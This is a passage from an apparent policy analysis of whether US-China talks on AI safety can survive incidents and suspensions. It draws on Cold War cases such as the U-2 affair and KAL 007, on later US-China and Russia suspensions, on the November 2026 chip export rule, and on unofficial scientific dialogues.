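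The model leaves out the other government, which makes its own calculation and may cancel first. In the model, anger fades steadily, although a second revelation can revive it. Leaders can lower D by explaining why they are attending, or raise it by making threats they will later have to abandon. An incident may also make a meeting more valuable, because the two sides have more to settle. A government that cancels can lose support among allies and voters who wanted the talks.

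### The U-2 and the Paris summit, 1960

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk, in the Ural Mountains. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris on 16 May to discuss Germany, disarmament and a ban on nuclear tests.

U-2s had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, and Soviet radar had detected them. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, Moscow saw no advantage in complaining publicly without proof, because that would have drawn attention to its inability to shoot the planes down. Khrushchev stayed with Eisenhower at Camp David in September 1959 and did not mention the flights.

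CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960) describes how Khrushchev released news of the U-2 shootdown in stages once he had the wreck and the pilot. On 5 May he announced that Soviet forces had shot down an American plane, but did not mention the pilot. American officials replied that it might be a weather plane whose pilot had had oxygen trouble. On 6 May a State Department spokesman said that the United States had never deliberately violated Soviet airspace. The next day Khrushchev revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and had confessed to spying. He said he had held this back "to see what the Americans would invent."

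Eisenhower took full responsibility at a news conference on 11 May, though he could have blamed a subordinate, and defended such spying as "a distasteful but vital necessity". The State Department history argues that Khrushchev would have gone ahead with the summit if Eisenhower had denied knowing about the flights and the United States had apologised. After the news conference, Soviet silence would have looked like accepting an American right to spy. According to a historian's account in Dickinson College's *U2 Affair* (2020), Khrushchev likewise hoped to exploit the shootdown without destroying the summit. Secretary of State Christian Herter, however, told senators that Khrushchev had decided to wreck the conference before he left Moscow, perhaps because he feared its outcome.

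In Paris, Khrushchev demanded that the United States condemn the flights, promise to end them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower revealed that he had already suspended them, but he refused the other terms. Khrushchev then proposed a delay of six to eight months, by which time Americans would have elected a new president, and withdrew Eisenhower's invitation to visit the Soviet Union in June. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, some of Eisenhower's advisers urged him that day to publish a full statement quickly because they expected the Soviets to publish theirs. Once both sides had blamed each other in public, neither leader could easily soften his terms.

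Khrushchev seems to have faced domestic pressure of his own. Charles Bohlen, an American diplomat who attended the session, reported him saying that the affair deeply involved the Soviet Union's internal politics, a remark Bohlen had never heard at such a meeting. The defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, stayed beside Khrushchev throughout the visit. Time's *The Fellow Traveler* reported that Malinovsky had joined the party only three days before the confrontation, and suggested that the army may have sent him to keep Khrushchev in line. The Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* describes Khrushchev defending himself, from May 1960 onward, against rivals who used the spy flights against him. These were Western guesses about what happened inside the Kremlin, but they fit a leader who had publicly committed himself to peaceful coexistence.

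In Washington, opposition politicians were slow to attack. On 17 May leading Democrats sent Eisenhower a telegram for Khrushchev, asking him not to put off the summit until after the election. The parties began to fight openly after the summit failed. John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for president, said that expressing regret would have been a reasonable condition, and Republicans cited the remark as proof that he was unfit for office. Eisenhower would have taken a similar political risk by apologising.

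### The conference that carried on

Meanwhile, American, British and Soviet officials were negotiating a test ban in Geneva. On 11 May, four days after Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets were holding the U-2 pilot, a group of scientists from the three countries began meeting there to plan research on detecting underground explosions. Jacobson and Stein, in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, found that the affair seemed to have no effect on the group's early work. On 18 May, as he left Paris, Khrushchev said his government would continue the Geneva negotiations.

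Eisenhower made the same choice at a meeting of his National Security Council on 24 May. Herter advised him to keep negotiating on both nuclear tests and disarmament, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Eisenhower agreed, saying that if the talks became futile, the Soviets should be the ones responsible. John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that the test-ban talks kept the United States "in a straitjacket", because it had stopped its own tests while the talks lasted.

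The diplomats reconvened on 27 May and met 68 times before the end of the year. But at the first meeting the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced that his country would do no research on its own territory, which embarrassed the Soviet scientists who had just presented a programme for it. The only treaty language the conference adopted after the summit was an annex on privileges and immunities. Jacobson and Stein write that the Soviet attitude changed markedly from the failure in Paris onward, though they note that the scientists had disagreed over important matters from the beginning.

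Separate ten-nation disarmament talks, also in Geneva, collapsed on 27 June when the five communist delegations walked out. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1960) reported the walkout on the same page as the news that the test-ban talks were continuing. Unlike the disarmament delegates, the test-ban negotiators had a pause in testing to preserve. Neither side was testing while they talked, and Khrushchev had warned that he would resume if the Americans did.

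### A Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty, in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. In July, Richard Stone, a Democratic senator from Florida, told a committee hearing that the Soviet Union had introduced a combat brigade into Cuba. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and other senior officials denied any increase in Soviet forces there. Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and supported the treaty, endorsed their denial.

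In August American intelligence concluded that Cuba did have a Soviet combat unit of 2,000 to 3,000 troops, and the administration began to inform members of Congress. Somebody leaked the report, and journalists phoned Church at home in Idaho, where he faced a difficult re-election campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings* argues that he tried to look tough because he feared appearing soft on Moscow. His earlier denial can only have increased that fear. According to Opinion Archives' *Standoff in Cuba*, he called a press conference in Boise on the evening of 30 August and demanded that the troops leave at once.

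Church, who controlled the hearings on the SALT II treaty, postponed them for a day to question Vance and the CIA director about the brigade. He said the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty while the troops remained. Senator Henry Jackson, who already opposed the treaty, declared it dead unless the troops left (Time's *The Storm over Cuba*). Yet officials insisted that the unit posed no offensive threat (Robinson's *USSR Cuba Force Clouds Debate on SALT*, 1979). They later found that it had been in Cuba for years. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* calls the affair "almost entirely devoid of substance".

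Carter made his position harder by declaring the situation unacceptable. Moscow refused to withdraw the brigade, and on 1 October he told the country that he had obtained Soviet assurances and would increase surveillance of Cuba. He asked senators not to reject a sound treaty because of the brigade. Senator S. I. Hayakawa, a Republican whom the White House had hoped to win over, accused him of accepting the situation he had rejected, and the Republican leader Howard Baker said that Carter had done nothing at all, according to press cuttings in the CIA's *(Sanitized) Newspaper Articles*. Carter had incurred the audience cost that Fearon described, over troops he could not force to leave.

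The controversy had begun to fade by late autumn. The committee finished examining the treaty in October, and Church planned to attach a reservation about the troops (NZPA-Reuter's *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T*). Then Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

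The dispute over the brigade delayed the treaty when little time was left. It is harder to say whether the Senate would otherwise have approved it. At one point in the ratification fight, Church gave it a 50-50 chance. He accepted a colleague's count, reported by the Idaho newspaper The Post Register, of 32 senators in favor and 17 opposed, which left about half the Senate undecided. Ratification needed 67 votes, and 34 could block it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains that even without ratification, each government had a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

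### Korean Air Lines flight 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. American and Soviet negotiators were about to resume talks in Geneva on medium-range missiles in Europe. Secretary of State George Shultz was due to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Madrid the following week.

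Officials in Washington considered penalties as severe as postponing the missile talks, according to Time's *Atrocity In the Skies*. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, wanted Shultz to cancel his meeting. Others appealed to linkage, the Nixon-era practice of making progress in one set of talks depend on the rival's conduct elsewhere. But Shultz recalled in his memoir, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the crisis, that by 3 September he and Reagan had decided to keep both the meeting and the arms talks. Reagan also disliked a proposal to expel Soviet intelligence officers. Shultz thought the Soviets would retaliate in a way that hurt the United States more, because it was an open society.

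In a televised speech on 5 September, Reagan called the shooting a crime, played a recording of the Soviet pilots and demanded an apology. He did not try to calm the public, but he kept the meeting in Madrid by presenting it as part of the protest. According to a White House text in the Reagan Library, Shultz would go because the United States must not miss a chance to give its views directly to decision-makers in Moscow. On this argument, cancelling would have spared the Soviets an unpleasant conversation. Gromyko did not apologise, and he warned that Soviet borders were sacred (Time's *Turning on the Heat*).

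The Geneva session opened on schedule, five days after the shooting. On 21 September Reagan announced that his negotiator, Paul Nitze, had new instructions addressing several Soviet concerns, and said that continuing arms control had been one of his first decisions after the attack (Reagan Library, 1983). He also reported long consultations with NATO allies. Several of those governments were preparing to accept new American missiles despite strong opposition at home, so they needed to show voters that Washington was negotiating, which made the talks more valuable to Reagan.

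Reagan settled for smaller penalties, giving up some cultural exchanges and plans for a consulate in Kiev. A newspaper analysis from that month, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, gave two reasons for his restraint. The first was that Washington had learned that punishing Moscow could backfire, because Carter's grain embargo had angered American farmers and a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline had infuriated allies. The second was that the Soviets were already so unpopular that "Reagan has nothing to prove."

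Later evidence made Reagan's decision not to cancel the talks look wiser. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*, American intelligence contradicted his account of what the Soviets had known, though one official still argued that they should have recognised a civilian airliner. If Reagan had cancelled the talks on the grounds that the Soviets had knowingly killed civilians, he would have had to defend that claim or explain why he was returning to the talks.

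The missile talks lasted only until the Soviets walked out that November. Thomas Simons, an American diplomat interviewed for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), recalled that the walkout had damaged the Soviets in world opinion and gained them nothing. A government that cancels talks can avoid serious harm to itself only if others accept its reason.

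### The balloon over Montana, 2023

On Wednesday 1 February 2023, people in Billings, Montana, photographed a white balloon high above the city. The Pentagon had been tracking it without telling the public. On Thursday it said the balloon was Chinese and was there to gather intelligence. On Friday Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, hours before he was due to leave. He would have been the first secretary of state to go there since October 2018.

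China's foreign ministry had expressed regret that morning, saying the balloon was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course. Wang, Delaney and Razdan reported in *Antony Blinken postpones China trip after Beijing confirms balloon spotted over Montana* that lawmakers were calling for it to be shot down. The Pentagon had decided against that for the moment because of the danger to people below, so the administration could not yet offer the public the most obvious response. Blinken had already been under heavy Republican pressure over the trip, according to *Blinken scraps rare Beijing trip over alleged China spy balloon*.

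A senior official told reporters that the decision to postpone the trip followed consultations with other agencies "as well as with Congress" (Washington Examiner's *Blinken postpones Beijing trip following Chinese spy balloon controversy*, 2023). Blinken said the balloon had undermined the purpose of the visit (DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon*, 2023). He had a point, since reporters in Beijing would have asked about little else. But the visit might also have been a good occasion to complain about the balloon in person, as Shultz's meeting in Madrid had been for his complaint.

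Officials said that Blinken would go when conditions were right and that they were confident they could stay in touch with Beijing until then. An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart that day. Blinken reached Beijing in June, more than four months late. By the end of that month, the Pentagon had concluded that the balloon had collected no intelligence while it crossed the country.

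### What made the difference?

| | U-2, 1960 | Brigade, 1979 | Flight 007, 1983 | Balloon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the public learned | Khrushchev's speeches, then a captured pilot | A leak and a senator's press conference | Official statements, then a recording of the pilots | Photographs from the ground |
| Lives lost | One, a Soviet fighter pilot hit by a Soviet missile | None | 269 | None |
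| Who chose the response | Khrushchev, committed to coexistence | Church and other senators, with Carter in office | Reagan, a known hawk | Biden and Blinken, under attack as too soft |
| Time to the next US presidential election | 6 months | 14 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| What stopped | The Paris summit | Progress on SALT II in the Senate | Some cultural exchanges and a planned consulate | Blinken's visit, until June |
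| What continued | The test-ban conference | Committee work on the treaty | The missile talks and the foreign ministers' meeting | Some diplomatic contact |

The four cases chosen here can show only whether an explanation fits them, not how often incidents break off talks. They are famous partly because three of them did damage, and historians rarely write about meetings that went ahead after an incident the press missed.

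Publicity mattered. Soviet leaders had put up with U-2 flights for almost four years, and the brigade had been in Cuba through earlier rounds of arms talks. The Pentagon says Chinese balloons had also crossed the United States before 2023, though it identified them only later. In each case the rival's conduct had changed much less than public knowledge of it. But the missile talks survived the destruction of flight 007, which was at least as public as any other incident in the table.

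The number of deaths is an even weaker explanation for the harm to talks. Shooting down the airliner killed far more people than the other three incidents combined, but it harmed talks the least. Reagan probably had reasons to keep negotiating that outweighed the deaths.

Reagan's reputation as a hawk may have been one of those reasons. Voters who already trusted him to be hard on Moscow did not need him to cancel a meeting, as Mattes and Weeks's experiments on hawks and doves would predict. Carter, Biden and Khrushchev were all easier to accuse of weakness. However, Reagan is the only hawk among the four, and he also had the failed embargo to learn from and allies to satisfy, so we can't separate the effect of his reputation from those other influences.

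Election timing is a poor explanation for why some talks broke off and others continued. Church and Reagan both faced voters in 14 months, but Church held up a treaty while Reagan kept his talks going. Blinken postponed his trip when the next presidential election was still 21 months away. The American election calendar probably mattered most to Khrushchev, who preferred to wait for Eisenhower's successor.

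The seniority of the participants better explains which talks survive public outrage. The Paris summit and the Beijing visit would both have produced pictures of leaders greeting each other in the middle of a scandal, while few voters could have named anyone at the test-ban talks in Geneva. There are exceptions, since Shultz met Gromyko in full view of the press and the ten-nation disarmament talks broke down even though no president took part. Talks between junior officials are easier to protect, but a leader still has to want them to continue. The AI dialogue is vulnerable because Bessent and He Lifeng chaired its September session themselves. Lower-level specialists could probably keep meeting through an outcry that stopped the two men from doing so.

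## Suspending talks as a penalty, and restarting them

Blinken postponed his visit to Beijing because going had become embarrassing at home. Governments also suspend talks they could easily hold, to punish a rival or get something from it. China has done this several times over Taiwan. The Soviet Union did it over American missiles in Europe, and Washington suspended its strategic stability dialogue with Russia shortly after Russian forces invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

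Linkage means tying one set of talks to a rival's conduct elsewhere. In an early attempt in 1969, Nixon and Kissinger delayed the start of strategic arms talks in the hope that Moscow would help them on Vietnam. They got little help, and the talks opened that November anyway. The opposite policy, insulation, means keeping one set of talks going whatever happens elsewhere. Eisenhower insulated the test-ban conference in 1960, and Reagan did the same for the missile talks after the Soviets shot down flight 007.

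Keeping talks separate from other disputes gives up a means of pressure, and opponents at home can ask why the talks go ahead whatever the rival does. It also needs both governments' cooperation, because either one can link the talks to other disputes on its own. In 2021 John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, wanted to treat climate separately from the rest of US-China relations. Foreign minister Wang Yi replied that the United States hoped climate cooperation could be an oasis, but that the desert around it would sooner or later swallow it.

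### Which side can afford to wait

A government can gain by threatening to suspend a channel that the other side needs more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI dialogue is worth 10 points a month to government A and 3 to government B. B suspends it and demands a concession that would lose A 12 points and gain B 6. After a little more than five weeks, A has lost more from the suspension than it would have lost by conceding. B can wait two months before its losses exceed what it hopes to gain. If both governments know these figures, A will probably concede early, even though B also loses from the suspension.

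A also has to consider the next demand. If conceding would lead B to repeat the threat once, A would lose 24 points in total by conceding. A can then hold out for 2.4 months, longer than B, so the threat should fail. A could also hide how much it values the talks, but it has to tell its own voters why they matter.

Suspending talks on a shared danger is a tempting penalty because the harm is hard to see. If talks cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a three-month suspension adds a quarter of a percentage point to the risk. In 399 cases out of 400, the suspension would not lead to a disaster that the talks would have prevented. But the danger also threatens the government that suspends the talks, and other countries exposed to it may object.

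### The Soviet return to Geneva

The Soviet delegation left the talks on medium-range missiles on 23 November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament voted to accept the new American missiles. Moscow said it would return only if NATO removed them. In December, Soviet negotiators also ended a round of the strategic arms talks without agreeing a date for the next.

The Soviet threat to walk out had been useful while West European voters could still stop the deployment. After the missiles arrived, the walkout gave NATO little reason to concede, and Western governments could blame Moscow for refusing to negotiate. Reagan's re-election on 6 November 1984 ended any Soviet hope of dealing with a different president. Soviet leaders also wanted to restrain his programme for missile defences in space.

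On 22 November the two governments announced that Shultz and Gromyko would meet in Geneva. In January 1985 the ministers agreed to negotiate on space weapons, long-range missiles and medium-range missiles together. The Nuclear and Space Talks opened on 12 March, nearly 16 months after the walkout, with the American missiles still in Europe. Moscow could describe the talks as entirely new, so it did not have to admit that it had dropped its condition. It had also added space weapons to the agenda.

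### The cyber working group

The United States and China set up a working group on cyber security in 2013. On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into the computers of American companies and a trade union. The officers were never likely to appear in an American court, so the charges were mainly a public accusation. China responded with a public penalty the same day by suspending the working group.

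Washington kept the charges, and by late August 2015 American officials were telling reporters that they had prepared sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit within weeks, and he sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's head of domestic security, ahead of him to negotiate. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial advantage. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline.

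The break lasted 16 months, and the old working group never resumed. China had suspended it to make Washington back down, but returned to talks in a more senior forum because Washington made a larger threat at a better time. Researchers still disagree about how much hacking the accord prevented.

### After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China held large military exercises around the island, and on 5 August its foreign ministry announced eight measures against channels with the United States. It cancelled:

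- talks between theatre commanders, who lead each side's forces in a region
- the regular policy talks between defence officials
- meetings on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

It also suspended:

- cooperation on returning illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- joint work against transnational crime
- cooperation on drugs
- talks on climate change

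Biden had no power to forbid Pelosi's trip, and nobody could undo it, so China's measures could at most discourage another one. Her successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei, but the military exercises probably influenced that choice more than the loss of climate meetings did.

The climate talks resumed first. Kerry had complained that suspending them punished the whole world, and China cared what the developing countries most exposed to climate change thought. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in Bali on 14 November 2022, during the United Nations climate conference, after a break of just over three months. The military talks stayed suspended until the presidents met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, more than 15 months after China cancelled them. The balloon affair had interrupted the recovery, and China also objected to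 American sanctions on its defence minister, Li Shangfu.

China resumed cooperation on drugs at Woodside too, and in return Washington lifted trade restrictions on a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. Washington had imposed them in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. More than 70,000 Americans a year were dying from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, which traffickers made largely from Chinese chemicals. The United States, like government A in the example, needed this channel far more than China did.

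### Nuclear talks with China and Russia

On 6 November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first arms control consultations in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had put off a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The sales continued, and there is no public sign that the second round took place before Biden left office. China had barely wanted the meeting, because it has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and little wish to explain its plans for them.

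Biden and Xi still agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons when they met in Lima that November, but the suspension left specialists without an obvious place to work out what the sentence meant.

Russia went further in 2023 by suspending its part in an existing treaty, New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February and blamed Western support for Ukraine, including help he said Ukraine had received for attacks on Russian bomber bases. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had already refused to restart them. Russia still promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding most of the information it owed Russia under the treaty, though it continued to give notice of some missile launches.

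In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump at first sounded favourable, but the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to do so, and that day he called for a new and better one. The United States and Russia did agree to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. After Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, their joint statement covered nuclear risk reduction among several other subjects (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026), but a statement of that kind does not restart inspections of missile bases.

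| Channel and start of the break | Trigger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-American missile talks, November 1983 | New American missiles in Western Europe | Nearly 16 months | Reagan's re-election and new talks that included space weapons |
| US-China cyber working group, May 2014 | Charges against five Chinese officers | 16 months | A threat of sanctions before Xi's state visit, then a new forum |
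| US-China climate talks, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Just over 3 months | The Bali meeting |
| US-China military and drug talks, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Just over 15 months | The Woodside meeting |
| US-China arms control consultations, July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | At least 6 months | No public restart under Biden |
| New START, February 2023 | Western support for Ukraine | Nearly 3 years | The treaty expired |

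None of these suspensions reversed the act that had provoked it. The suspending government sometimes won a smaller concession in exchange for returning, as Moscow did on space weapons and Beijing did on the forensic institute. But these cases probably make suspension look less effective than it is, because when a government gives in to a private threat, the talks continue and historians may never hear about the threat.

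### The chip rules of November 2026

*China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry listed the AI dialogue among ten results of the September 2026 trade talks, along with tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

Washington soon tested how well the dialogue could withstand a trade dispute. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American chips, but some had been renting computing power from foreign data centres that could buy them. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips they know are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)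 puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

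The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent therefore runs both the department behind the chip rule and the American side of the AI dialogue. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that American agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Bessent can cite his part in the rule when critics at home call him soft on China, which helps the AI talks, but he cannot tell Beijing that another department was responsible.

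China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", and asked Washington to settle the matter through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Neither ministry publicly threatened to suspend a channel. The Bloomberg report *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, carried by The Straits Times, suggested that the dispute might affect the coming AI dialogue.

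The summit went ahead, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, another Bloomberg report, explained this partly by divisions inside the American government, which Beijing thought were driving the new restrictions. Beijing therefore had good reason to stay close to the president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expected China to negotiate hard before the December summit but to avoid reimposing its controls on rare earths, because that would wreck the truce.

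Other channels kept working that week. The maritime safety group, one of the forums China had cancelled in 2022, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times. Farm officials held their first talks under the new Board of Trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). On the second day, China announced that its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States would stay suspended until 27 January. The China specialist Bonnie Glaser noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the new date roughly matched the end of the truce. Beijing could still reimpose the ban, its strongest trade weapon. A day after the announcement, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China.

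Nothing public shows that the round of the AI dialogue UDN had reported for 27 November took place. If China let the date pass because of the chip rule, that would be a tacit suspension, which is easy to deny and reverse. The farm talks suggest that China did not freeze the whole trade mechanism, but it could have suspended only the AI dialogue. If the round was missed, it may equally be because the organisers needed more time.

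### Does the trade mechanism protect the AI talks?

The trade mechanism has probably helped the AI talks more than it has hurt them so far, because both presidents want to keep the truce and so want its negotiators to keep talking. Xinhua's Turkish-language report *Çin Başbakan Yardımcısı He Lifeng, Ian Bremmer ile ekonomik diyalog konusunu görüştü* says He Lifeng told Bremmer, an American political risk consultant, on 4 December that China wanted to keep using the trade consultations to settle differences.

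The danger will be greater in January. If the truce lapses on the 10th, Bessent and He may stop meeting or have time only for tariffs, and the AI dialogue could end because of an expiry date, as New START did. The US government will accept comments on the chip rule until the 19th, so it could still soften the rule, which gives China something to bargain for. A new Congress also takes office that month, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats intended to press for stricter chip controls. HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白* (2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman was still listing the November rule among his government's grievances on 1 December.

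Past practice suggests that China is more likely to suspend talks over Taiwan than over chips. It suspended talks over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, but has tended to answer American chip controls with export controls of its own, such as the mineral ban of December 2024. At Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety and warned that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks (The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026)). China's response to a large American arms sale to Taiwan could show which request mattered more to him.

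The two governments may also misjudge who needs the talks. Chinese commentators thought that fear had led Washington to agree to talks, whereas Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve them (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). If each side believes that the other has more to lose, both may wait for the other to give in, and the break could last longer than either intended.

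### How talks start again

The Woodside meeting took six months to prepare. Jake Sullivan met Wang Yi in Vienna in May 2023, senior American officials visited Beijing over the summer, and Sullivan and Wang met again in Malta in September. The presidents' meeting gave officials a deadline and let both leaders present the return to talks as a joint decision. It also restarted military contacts. The two countries' top generals spoke by video in December, and the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024. The AI talks that the presidents ordered at the same meeting seem to have ended after one round. A summit can restart a channel that already has staff and a routine much more easily than it can sustain a new one.

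Giving talks a new name helps a government return to them without withdrawing its complaint. Moscow returned to arms talks in 1985 under a new name, the Nuclear and Space Talks, and Beijing joined the cybercrime dialogue in 2015 without reviving the earlier working group. But renaming talks can lose useful knowledge. No public evidence shows that anyone who attended the Geneva round on AI in 2024 also attended the New York talks in 2026.

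Intermediaries have a mixed record. In March 1984, during the Soviet walkout, the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft travelled to Moscow with a private American group. He carried a letter from Reagan to the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, but Chernenko did not meet him. Kissinger was more successful in July 2023, when he met both Xi and Li Shangfu in Beijing. Li had refused to meet the American defence secretary the month before. But Blinken and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had already been to Beijing, so Kissinger may only have confirmed that China was ready to talk. That October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison publicly urged the two governments to begin talks on AI.

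### What unofficial dialogues can do

Scowcroft's companions belonged to the Dartmouth Conference, a series of meetings between prominent American and Soviet citizens. Norman Cousins, the editor who later campaigned for the test-ban treaty, started it with Eisenhower's encouragement. The first meeting was at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in October 1960, five months after the Paris summit collapsed. Participants were meeting in Massachusetts when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, and they decided to carry on. So an unofficial dialogue can continue through a crisis that would stop many official ones. It is much harder to establish that the conference ever shortened a break between governments, and Scowcroft's trip is evidence that it didn't.

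The Pugwash Conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic instruments that could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer inspections. Khrushchev took up the proposal in a letter to Kennedy that December, but it did not settle their dispute over inspections.

Scientists also kept in touch during the break of 1983 to 1985, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences went on meeting its Soviet counterparts. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, a kind of access Moscow had refused for decades. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet and American sources to study such contacts.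 He found that scientists influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence, but that much depended on whether they could reach the top leader, as they could under Gorbachev.

The same condition applies in China, where a few well-connected scientists might matter more than a large public campaign. Some of them take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva round, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Geneva readouts contain no sign that the governments discussed this proposal.

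The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had been running for more than four years when the official AI talks lapsed after Geneva, and it continued. Both countries therefore still had people who knew the subject and one another when the governments returned to it in 2026. Those contacts are useful, but Trump and Xi ordered the new dialogue, and no public document credits the scholars with persuading them. Participants, who have an interest in claiming results, wrote many of the favourable accounts of unofficial talks.

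Some unofficial meetings involve people much closer to power. On 12 November 2026, a week before the Shenzhen summit, American party figures and business people met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing for a "political dialogue". Liu Haixing, who heads the Communist Party's international department, took part, according to UA.News' *China and US hold dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026). Published accounts do not mention AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Unofficial dialogues can maintain that habit among experts while official talks are suspended, but only serving officials can answer an incident line.

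## Spying fears and technical exchange

Officials cannot agree on which AI accidents require a warning without discussing what models can do and how laboratories test them. A rival could use some of that knowledge, so critics can describe almost any serious meeting on AI safety as giving away secrets. American and Chinese nuclear scientists faced the same charge in 1999, when a spy scandal helped end five years of exchanges between their laboratories.

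### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

In 1994 scientists from three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began an exchange programme with Chinese nuclear institutes. Their partners included the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. China was negotiating a worldwide ban on nuclear tests at the time, and few of its weapons scientists had worked on arms control. The Americans knew little about how China guarded its plutonium and enriched uranium.

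Some of the work was on verification, or checking that another country is keeping an arms control promise. For a test ban, that includes telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The scientists also worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. A well-run storage site has cameras and sensors to keep outsiders away, and rules that stop any employee from removing material alone. Its staff measure how much material each container holds and compare the result with their written records to detect theft. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment of this kind at the China Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing.

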